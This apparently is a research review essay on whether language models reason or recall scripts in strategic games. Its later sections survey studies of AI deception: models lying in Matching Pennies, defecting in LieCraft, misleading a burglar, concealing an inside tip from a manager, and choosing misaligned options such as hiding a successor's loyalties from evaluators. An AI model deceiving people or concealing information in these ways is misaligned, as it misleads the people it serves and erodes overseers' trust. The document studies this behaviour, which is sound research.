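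A responder who can get 40 points by rejecting an offer should refuse anything below 40 if it calculates the payoffs, but would refuse only offers below about 30 if it repeats what it has learned people do. Only offers between 30 and 40 therefore distinguish calculation from memory. In the original design, each model also made the offers, and seven of nine models never made one in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same schedule of offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50), with twenty games at each.

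The sorting rule has a weakness under this schedule. A responder with the human threshold would refuse the four lowest offers and accept the other five. Only the acceptances of 33 and 37 would lose points, so 78% of its decisions would fit the new payoffs and the rule would class it as following them. Bin Tareaf notes that a model can also score well by rejecting almost everything, and he relies on thresholds instead. In this table, a threshold is the highest offer that a model usually refuses.

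| What happened when rejecting paid 40 | Models | Threshold before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the profitable threshold | R1-Distill | 37 after the change |
| Moved up | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B | 25 to 33, 33 to 40 |
| Moved down | Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral | 33 to 10, 50 to 45 |
| Did not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 | Unchanged |
| Adopted roughly the human threshold | Qwen3-32B | None to 30 |
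| Had no threshold after the change | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 | None after the change |

R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the twelve, refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. This counts as inference under the definition used here. But Bin Tareaf had switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, so R1-Distill was probably the only one that worked through a chain of thought before choosing. Its advantage might come from being able to calculate before it answered, and one small model is weak evidence for a claim about reasoning models in general.

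Counting only one success in twelve may also be slightly harsh. Bin Tareaf says that Qwen2.5-7B moved in the right direction but did not reach the right threshold. If its threshold of 40 means it refused offers up to and including 40, it lost nothing, because refusing an offer of 40 also pays 40.

He considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary because it accepted offers of 33 and 37 when refusing would have paid more. But I would expect a memorised human threshold to appear in the standard game too, and the model had none there.

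The model set a threshold only once rejecting had a reward, so it did respond to the incentive and may have recalled only where to set the threshold. Qwen3-14B ended at 33, one step higher on the schedule, and is classed as having moved partway towards the payoffs. One step is a small difference for attributing one model's behaviour to memory and the other's to partial calculation.

Several models followed neither the payoffs nor the human habit. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in all 540 games, including offers of 10 when refusing would have paid 40. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 refused nearly every offer in the standard game, where refusing pays nothing. These models do not seem to have taken the situation into account. An average rejection rate would have made Qwen3-8B appear to follow the script and the other two appear to follow the payoffs.

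### Do models reproduce the published result in the first place?

Models' play in the standard games mostly doesn't resemble the published numbers, as it should if they were reciting published experiments. Across studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in roughly 20% to 50% of rounds, and none of the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested fell in that range. Most cooperated in more than 80% of rounds, and two hardly ever did. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, finds similar departures in earlier research, where models tend to make more equal offers than people and reject fewer unfair ones.

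The public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pool, is more revealing because a script should include how a situation develops. People start by contributing about half of what they have, then contribute less as the game goes on. Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people's first contribution, but none matched the last, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start. If these models have a script for the game, it covers the opening but not the ending. They may instead have learned general advice, such as to share fairly and cooperate. Such advice is common in text about games, and post-training may also encourage it.

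### Defecting in the last round for no reason

When people know how many rounds a prisoner's dilemma will last, they tend to defect more in the final one, because the other player can no longer retaliate. In SILICA's changed version, defecting loses points in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models with usable data showed some final-round defection of this kind.

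This is the best evidence of script recall in the study. A model that had misunderstood the payoffs should have defected in any round, but these errors fell exactly where defection belongs in the familiar game. Despite these errors, the sorting rule would count Qwen3-32B as following the payoffs, because it cooperated in about 97% of all rounds. It had also cooperated in 95% of rounds in the standard game, so its cooperation in the first nine rounds could have been its default.

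### The naming game and a mistaken explanation

Twenty-four copies of a model play the naming game. The program pairs them at random, and each copy proposes one of ten names and remembers its last five interactions. In the standard version, a pair succeeds when its two names match. Bin Tareaf says a convention has formed when at least 95% of the last 50 interactions are matches, so the earliest one can form is at the 50th interaction.

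Six models formed a convention at that moment. In the five for which he had kept full records, all of the first twenty interactions were matches on the first name in the list. Chance would have produced a match about one time in ten. He first concluded that the models were recalling the outcome of a known experiment without negotiating.

Then he noticed that every agent had seen the names in the same order, and that the program replaced any unreadable answer with the first name on the list. He gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with random names. The five models still agreed, but they now needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still settled on the same name, so they were biased toward the name itself and not just toward the top of the list.

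Agents can share a preference for one name without any memory of the experiment. This preference is closer to an effect of output probability, in which some answers are likely whatever the question, although nobody measured how common the names were. Bin Tareaf also reports that conventions still formed when the payoffs rewarded *mismatching*. He treats this as a sign that the finding is robust, but it also means that the agents kept matching when matching was no longer rewarded.

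He found the flaw by reading transcripts, and he discloses it. Similar flaws could remain in the other games, because he worked alone and no independent analyst has checked his work.

### The case for reasoning

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which models from OpenAI, Google and, in one tournament, Anthropic played each other and standard strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The models wrote a short rationale with each of their nearly 32,000 moves. The payoffs never changed, but the chance that a match would end after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament.

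That chance determines whether cooperation pays. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. If the chance of ending is p, a match lasts 1/p rounds on average, so the expected scores are

always cooperating = 3/p

always defecting = 5 + (1/p − 1)

Cooperating earns more than defecting when p is below 50%. At 25%, cooperating earns 12 points and defecting earns 8. At 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly chose the option that earns more, cooperating 85% of the time when p was 10%, 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time at the same values of p.

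Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that models could not have played these matches from memory, because the lengths were unpredictable and some opponents played at random or were themselves language models. This rules out copying a stored match, but a model could still follow a script such as tit-for-tat, which can be played against any opponent and requires knowing only their last move. The lesson that cooperation suits long matches and defection suits short ones is also well known, so Gemini could have worked it out or recalled it. The tournaments can't distinguish these possibilities, because the textbook lesson is correct for the standard payoffs.

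They also point to the models' contrasting styles of play, which they call fingerprints. They argue that recall should have made the models play alike if all had been trained on the same literature. But that literature contains several lessons, and two models could recall different ones or differ because of their post-training. GPT-4o mini's style looks more like habit than calculation, since it cooperated most where cooperation had the lowest payoff.

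A style of play can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 instructions to play strategically and maximise its payoff, written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list with the same meaning. When both players had the list, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often. Changes of format had a similar effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, about half as much effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and almost none on DeepSeek V3.2. Payne and Alloui-Cros used identical prompts for all their models, so format doesn't explain the differences they found, but another prompt might have produced different styles of play.

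Payne and Alloui-Cros also take one of Gemini's mistakes as a sign that its rationale shaped its move and was not added afterwards. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini once wrote that a match would last four rounds on average, and then cooperated, which it almost never did there. The correct average was 1.33 rounds, and four would be right for a 25% chance of ending. Their reading is plausible, but the same rationale names tit-for-tat and lists its virtues much as a textbook would. A model can recall a rationale and still use it to choose a move.

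### The same game in different words

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, changed the payoffs and the wording separately. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, "defect" had the payoffs that "cooperate" normally has, and vice versa. A model that cooperates in the standard game because of the payoffs should choose "defect" in the altered one.

Ong described the game in three ways. One prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Another left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third called the actions X and Y and replaced years in prison with lost dollars. With the standard payoffs, the models rarely chose "defect" or its equivalent, and never did so more than 25% of the time. These are the shares of 20 runs in which they chose it on the first move after the swap:

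| Model | Game named | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Mistral Nemo, reasoning first | 0% | 15% | 75% |
| Mistral Nemo, answer only | 0% | 0% | 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", even after the payoffs were swapped. That choice is reasonable in the swapped game, where "cooperate" brings a shorter prison sentence whatever the other player does. But it is the generous action under the original payoffs and the selfish one under the swapped payoffs, so choosing it both times is evidence that the models followed the word rather than calculating. They were able to use the payoffs, since both usually switched under neutral wording.

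A bias toward the word "cooperate" could explain some of this without any script, and Ye and colleagues found that moral language made models more cooperative. GPT-4o's written reasoning is harder to explain that way. When the game's name was removed, GPT-4o still recognised the prisoner's dilemma, and it correctly reported the swapped prison sentences for two players who make the same choice. But it then wrote that a lone defector goes free, which is true only in the standard game. This is a capture error, and it made "cooperate" look like the right choice.

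When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it seemed less likely to switch if the prompt still mentioned the prisoners, and more likely to switch if the wording was neutral. However, 20 runs per condition are too few to establish either difference. Ong did not test any reasoning models. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to repeated games, changing the payoffs and action names in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors.

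### Games with no published result

Another approach is to avoid familiar games. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B random payoff tables for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model had to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The best of its four attempts came close in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the two-action figure to 10%.

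Nie and colleagues conclude that the model succeeds on famous games through recall. But their comparison doesn't separate familiarity from difficulty, because the solution to a random table is often an exact mixture of several actions, while the prisoner's dilemma has a single best action. Further training on new tables with two or three actions raised success on the five-action games to 61%, so a model of this size can learn a method that extends to larger games.

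The strongest current models do much better on unfamiliar games. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new card betting games, and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches across 50 of them. One game has two rounds of betting, chances to peek at the opponent's cards, and a rule that a King lowers the value of a hand. On 27 games whose equilibrium the researchers could calculate, the leading models did as well as equilibrium play, while weaker ones lost to it.

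No text contained the solutions to these newly generated games, so the leading models must have worked from the rules, perhaps with general lessons from poker. This is far better evidence of inference than success in a famous game, and it covers models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are much more capable than any in SILICA. It doesn't show how they would play a famous game with altered payoffs, because the new games have no well-known answer that the models could wrongly repeat.

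## Does deceptive behaviour depend on how common such behaviour is in the training text?

Training text could affect both a model's propensity to deceive and its skill at deceiving. A model trained on many stories in which AI systems lie might lie more often, and one trained on many accounts of successful tricks might get better at working out what would mislead someone.

A model's propensity to deceive can change a great deal while its skill at deceiving presumably stays the same. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) told GPT-4 that a burglar wanted to steal an expensive item and that GPT-4 wanted to prevent this, then asked which of two rooms it would point out to him. GPT-4 chose the wrong room 98% of the time. When the visitor only wanted to look at the item and the prompt gave no reason to mislead him, GPT-4 chose the wrong room 0.4% of the time.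 That figure rose to 60% when GPT-4 first had to write about outmanoeuvring rivals, by unethical means if necessary.

The best evidence about training text concerns propensity, because researchers have changed the text and measured what happened.

### Adding and removing documents about AI

People write a lot about AI systems that deceive their makers, both in fiction and in AI safety research. A model playing an AI assistant might predict that the assistant will scheme, and so scheme itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Misalignment here means acting against the developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

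They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and varied the material about AI:

- natural text, as a baseline
- filtered text, with nearly all discussion of AI removed
- natural text plus invented documents in which AI systems behave badly
- natural text plus invented documents in which AI systems behave well

The invented documents made up about 1% of the text and included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

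The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated matching documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 were withheld items. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any post-training:

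| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Withheld items |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

This is causal evidence that text about AI can change which action a model chooses. The questions also cover flattery, power-seeking and deliberate underperformance, so the scores measure misaligned choices in general, not just deception.

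The filtering result is hard to interpret because the filter removed every document that mentioned terms such as "large language models" or "OpenAI", including a news report about the ethics of military AI. The filtered model was therefore trained on less text about AI in general, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to the loss of stories about misconduct.

### Did the models learn scripts or a general disposition?

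The two kinds of invented document seem to have worked differently. The misaligned ones raised the rate by six percentage points on matching questions and hardly at all on withheld items, as one would expect if the model recalled what an AI had done in a particular scenario. The aligned ones had almost the same effect on both sets, as one would expect if the model had acquired a general disposition. One way to summarise this is

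spread = change on withheld items / change on matching questions

A spread near 0 means that the effect stayed with the matching questions, and a spread near 1 means that it extended fully to the withheld ones. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only near the end of training, which changes the picture:

| Documents added | When | Matching questions | Withheld items | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
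| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 40% | 0.1 |
| Misaligned | Last tenth of training | 67% | 60% | 0.9 |
| Misaligned | Short extra stage at the end | 74% | 68% | 1.0 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 6% | 0.9 |
| Aligned | Last tenth of training | 6% | 4% | 0.9 |
| Aligned | Short extra stage at the end | 1% | 1% | 0.9 |

When the misaligned documents came late, their effect spread as widely as that of the aligned ones. The evidence for recall therefore comes from a single row, and it is weak. In that row, the effect was less than six points larger on matching questions than on withheld items, and each of the four scores behind that comparison has a standard error of one or two points. The researchers also trained only one model per condition.

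A score near 50% is ambiguous. Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that chose at random, or always chose the first option, would make the misaligned choice half the time. The baseline model had the strongest tendency to choose by position. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the model lost a slight preference for good conduct without gaining one for misconduct. The scores of 67% and 74% don't have this ambiguity.

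The results in the table also count against a simple effect of frequency. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout had about eleven times as much of this material in its training text as the models given it only at the end, yet it made fewer misaligned choices. Its rate of misaligned choices fell sharply near the start of the last tenth of training, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the fall. How recently a model was trained on such documents seems to matter at least as much as how often.

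A broad script could also produce a wide spread. Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers a tempting option and turns it down, and this pattern would fit almost any question in the test.

Other results suggest that the models learned something fairly specific. Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain fiction to include kind and reliable AI characters, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. Adding these stories helped far less than adding documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest this may be mainly because the documents resemble the test questions. The stories are also mostly plot and scenery, so they contain less about AI for their length. If frequency does explain the results, what matters is probably how often the training text shows AI systems facing this kind of choice, rather than how often it shows well-behaved AI systems in general. The aligned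 documents also made little difference to the models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness.

### The effect of post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which included instruction tuning and practice with preferred and rejected answers. The misaligned documents now had the opposite effect from the one expected, but only if they had been present throughout:

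| Documents added before post-training | Matching questions, before and after | Withheld items, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% → 35% | 40% → 29% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% → 27% | 40% → 19% |
| Misaligned, last tenth | 67% → 45% | 60% → 38% |
| Misaligned, extra stage | 74% → 46% | 68% → 39% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% → 13% | 6% → 10% |

The model trained on misaligned documents throughout fell below the baseline on both sets of questions. If it had stored scripts for misconduct, it should have stayed above the baseline on the matching questions, and if it had a general bad disposition, it should have stayed above on both sets. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with long exposure to bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Research on toxic text supports this idea, but Tice and colleagues did not test it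 on their own models. The idea also does not explain why the models given the documents late in training stayed about ten points above the baseline.

The aligned model got slightly worse but remained the best of the five. Its advantage also persisted after further training on code and multiple-choice questions, but didn't protect it from harmful training. After training on subtly dangerous medical advice, for example, all the models started giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

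These models are small by current standards, and Tice and colleagues did not give them the reinforcement learning that reasoning models receive. The test also supplied the misaligned option, so a model could choose to hide its successor's loyalties without knowing how to do it. The results therefore don't measure skill at deception.

### One game with ten cover stories

Another way to look for scripts is to change a game's setting while keeping its rules. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) designed a card game for this purpose in *LieCraft*. They avoided existing deception games such as Diplomacy and Avalon because models may have memorised the many strategy guides for them online.

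Five players go on a series of missions. Before each one, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission and tries to expose traitors, or a defector, who sabotages it without being caught. Defecting requires deception, so the choice measures a player's propensity to deceive. The game has ten themes with the same rules. In the fantasy theme the players are on a quest, while in the insurance theme cooperators approve claims fairly and defectors deny them for profit.

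Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. These are the shares of missions on which some of them chose to defect:

| Model | Fantasy | Financial crisis | Insurance | Parenting | Average of all ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 10% | 1% | 11% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 61% | 3% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 17% | 5% | 25% | 22% |
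| Llama 3.3 | 20% | 58% | 3% | 11% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 85% | 0% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 87% | 77% | 78% | 80% |

The theme strongly affected how often most models defected. Gemma 3 never defected as an insurer but defected in 81% of missions about parenting, although the rules and rewards were the same. A model that decided from the rewards alone would have defected at similar rates in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash was least affected by the theme and nearly always defected.

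It is much less clear that frequency explains the pattern. Averaged over the twelve models, defection was most common in the financial crisis (46%) and least common in insurance (14%), yet crooked traders and insurers who refuse to pay are both familiar figures in fiction and news. The models also differed in which themes they defected in most. Qwen2.5 defected far more in the fantasy theme than elsewhere, as it might if stories of treacherous companions had influenced it, while Gemma 3 defected far less there than it usually did. If the frequency of such plots on the web were the main cause, models trained on similar text should have defected more in the same themes.

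The themes also differ morally. Denying a sick person's claim is worse than spoiling an imaginary quest, and a model might respond to that difference by reasoning about harm. Claude's choices fit this explanation. It often defected only in the fantasy theme and in a criminal theme, where the moral roles are reversed and defecting means going along with undercover police.

Here too, models that defected more often weren't necessarily better at it. Claude was among the least likely to defect, but it was the most successful when it did, winning nearly half of those games. Gemini defected constantly and was less successful. Olson and colleagues didn't break skill down by theme, so their results can't show whether models lie better in familiar settings.

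### Do models lie when lying pays?

Changing the payoffs helps separate calculation from habit in non-deceptive games, and the same method works for lies. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, used Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose A or B. One wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. The model chose first, then sent the other player a message in its own words before the other player chose. The prompt didn't mention deception, but the model could gain by misstating its choice if the other player believed it.

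Two changes made lying useless. In one, every payoff was zero. In the other, the other player had already chosen by the time the message arrived. A third version kept the incentive but reminded the model that lying is morally wrong. Each of eight models played each version 144 times, and five showed a clear response to both of the changes that made lying useless:

| Model | Lying can pay | All payoffs zero | Message comes too late | Moral reminder |
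|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 28% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 22% | 17% | 40% |

These models did not simply lie whenever a prompt looked like a competitive game. The effect of timing is especially informative because the order of play changed while the payoffs stayed the same. Some of the false messages may have been accidents, since the models pick words partly at random, but accidents should not become rarer when lying no longer helps them.

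Llama 3 seems to have lied partly out of habit and partly in response to incentives. It lied in about a fifth of the games where lying was useless, and more than twice as often when lying could help.

Two other explanations remain possible. Taylor and Bergen counted a lie only if the message clearly named the wrong choice. If a model sent vaguer messages when nothing was at stake, its measured rate of lying would fall even if it were no more honest. A script could also include the timing, since anyone who has read about poker knows that a bluff has to come before the opponent acts. Taylor and Bergen accept that the training text probably includes these games and strategies for them, but think their version with messages is much less likely to be there.

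The incentive to lie did not fully explain the lying. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by making the same risky choice, and a safe choice protects a player whose partner backs out. Only Claude 3 Opus lied significantly less in this cooperative game than in Matching Pennies. In 164 of the 172 lies that the eight models told in Stag Hunt, the model promised the risky choice and then made the safe one. Such a lie can encourage a partner to take the risk, but the liar gains little from it, so it may reflect caution as much as strategy.

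Newer models' behaviour also varies widely between games. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three models, including GPT-5.2, write a private plan, announce an action and then act. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the announcements that models broke were ones they had privately planned to break. However, a plan can come from a script, just as a chain of thought can.

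### Familiar tricks and the skill of deceiving

Hagendorff's burglar tasks were an early test of skill at deception. He wrote eight basic scenarios without templates from the literature and used GPT-4 to produce 120 versions of each. Four tested whether the model understood false beliefs. In the other four, the model had to mislead the burglar by pointing out a room or choosing which box to label as valuable. GPT-4 nearly always succeeded in the simpler versions.

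The new wording doesn't rule out script recall, because the plots closely follow classic false-belief tests. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, adds that the prompt states what each character knows and gives the model a goal it can achieve only by deception. The model doesn't have to infer that the burglar is ignorant or that misleading him would help.

The harder versions are more revealing. In these, a friend warns that the burglar expects a trick and knows that the model plans to name the wrong room. The way to mislead him is now to tell the truth, because he will go to the other room. These are the shares of successful deceptions:

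| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point out a room, burglar unsuspecting | 90% | 98% | Not tested |
| Point out a room, burglar expects a trick | 6% | 12% | 70% |
| Label a box, burglar unsuspecting | 98% | 100% | Not tested |
| Label a box, burglar expects a trick | 3% | 62% | 73% |

A model that had merely lost track of the items should have been right about half the time. ChatGPT was right in 3% to 6% of cases, which suggests it kept using the ordinary trick after the story had made it useless. This looks like a capture error, and Hagendorff thought ChatGPT was mistaking the harder tasks for the easier ones. A trained preference for honesty can't explain these failures, because the honest answer was the correct one.

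GPT-4 got much better at choosing which room to point out when the prompt told it to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge. It could apparently make the inference but often didn't without this help. Hagendorff suggested that the models learned these abilities from patterns in descriptions of deception in their training text, but he didn't measure how common such descriptions were. His results come from 2023 models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

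### Creating a false belief by moving things around

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a more demanding test, which reverses the false-belief task by giving the model a belief to create. For example, the model may have to make Olivia think the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is somewhere else. The model can't talk to Olivia, but it can send people in and out of rooms and move objects. The harder goals combine up to three beliefs, some of them about what another person believes.

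Six models and a group of 40 people attempted 600 tasks, 440 of which involved a false belief. For every task, Slater and colleagues also made a conventional version in which the model read a finished story and answered questions about it. These are the success rates for false beliefs, calculated from their counts:

| Model | Answering questions about the story | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
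| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at answering questions but among the weaker ones at creating the beliefs. This gap could reflect familiarity, because text probably contains many more questions about finished belief stories than plans for producing them. But creating the beliefs is also harder in itself, since the model must take several steps and satisfy every part of the goal at once.

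GPT-5 had no such gap and was the only model to do better than the human participants, who scored between it and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its success is fairly good evidence of inference, because a program generated the combinations of goals and the model had to find a sequence of actions that achieved them all. Success on the simplest tasks is weaker evidence, since a model could create a single false belief by acting out the familiar plot.

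All the models, like the human participants, were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs. Slater and colleagues take this as a good sign for safety, though they note that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. A simple explanation is that creating a false belief requires hiding something from the character as well as showing them something.

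The tasks took place in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and at a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues report that the models' success varied more between settings than people's did, and suggest that models may rely more on associations between words. The variation they measured is small, however. GPT-5's success rate on false beliefs had a variance of 0.0017 across the five settings. With 88 tasks in each setting and a success rate of 80%, chance alone would give about

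0.8 × 0.2 / 88 = 0.0018

This calculation treats the tasks as independent, but the same 88 goals appeared in every setting. That should reduce the variation due to chance, so a small effect of setting is still possible. Any such effect is much smaller than the differences between themes in LieCraft, where models chose whether to deceive. In this test, the prompt told models which belief to create and gave no reason for wanting it, so the test measured skill at deception rather than propensity to deceive.

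### When is a deception strategic?

A model can deceive often and successfully without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain this with a scale that biologists developed for animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. Only a poker player's deception is strategic in the paper's sense, because the player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would act differently if the opponent seemed to know better.

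A dog whines at the door to be let out, then plays in the garden. Like the poker player, it may understand that its owner will think it needs the toilet, or, like the opossum, it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Seeing it whine again would fit both explanations, so Smith and colleagues suggest observing what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on, it has probably just learned a response. Calling a model's deception strategic similarly requires evidence from counterfactual scenarios, in which researchers change what the other party believes and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

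Shkolnikov ran a test of this kind on a well-known scenario in which a model plays Alpha, an automated trader. Alpha receives an inside tip and trades on it, and the model must then say whether Alpha had received non-public information. The answer goes to a manager, Amy. The prompt stated either that she knew nothing about the source of the trade or that she already knew about the tip. A lie could mislead her only in the first case. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, so that a random choice of words would not be mistaken for a preference.

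Gemma 4's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know than when she did, and Qwen 3.6's was 13 points higher. A model that only continued the familiar story of a guilty trader should have denied the tip in both cases. But the effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 and 1). A follow-up on the exact wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

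Other parts of the experiment look more like habit. Telling the model that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made concealment slightly more likely even when concealment would lose money. This is only suggestive, since checks indicated that the models had not reliably taken in the payoffs. The models were also much more likely to conceal the tip when the prompt spelled out the tactic (describing the trade as the result of public analysis) than when it gave only a goal and a reason to hide the truth. The difference was 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A model might fail to conceal something because it didn't come up with the tactic or because it had little tendency to use it, so this result doesn't separate skill from propensity.

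Smith and colleagues expect such tests to be difficult, because a change to the prompt can have more than one effect. A model may treat the trading scenario as a request to play a dishonest character, in which case it isn't trying to fool the person who wrote the prompt. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario about a secret agent questioned by the president, it described the agent's posture and steady voice as if writing a novel. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Gemini models that were told they were Qwen, a different company's model, kept saying so under ordinary questioning, and Smith and colleagues doubt that this counts as lying.

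Researchers can usually infer what an animal believes from what it does by assuming that it wants food or safety, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so several combinations may fit the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying models that carry out tasks as well as talk, because an action that contradicts a statement is better evidence of deception than two statements that contradict each other.
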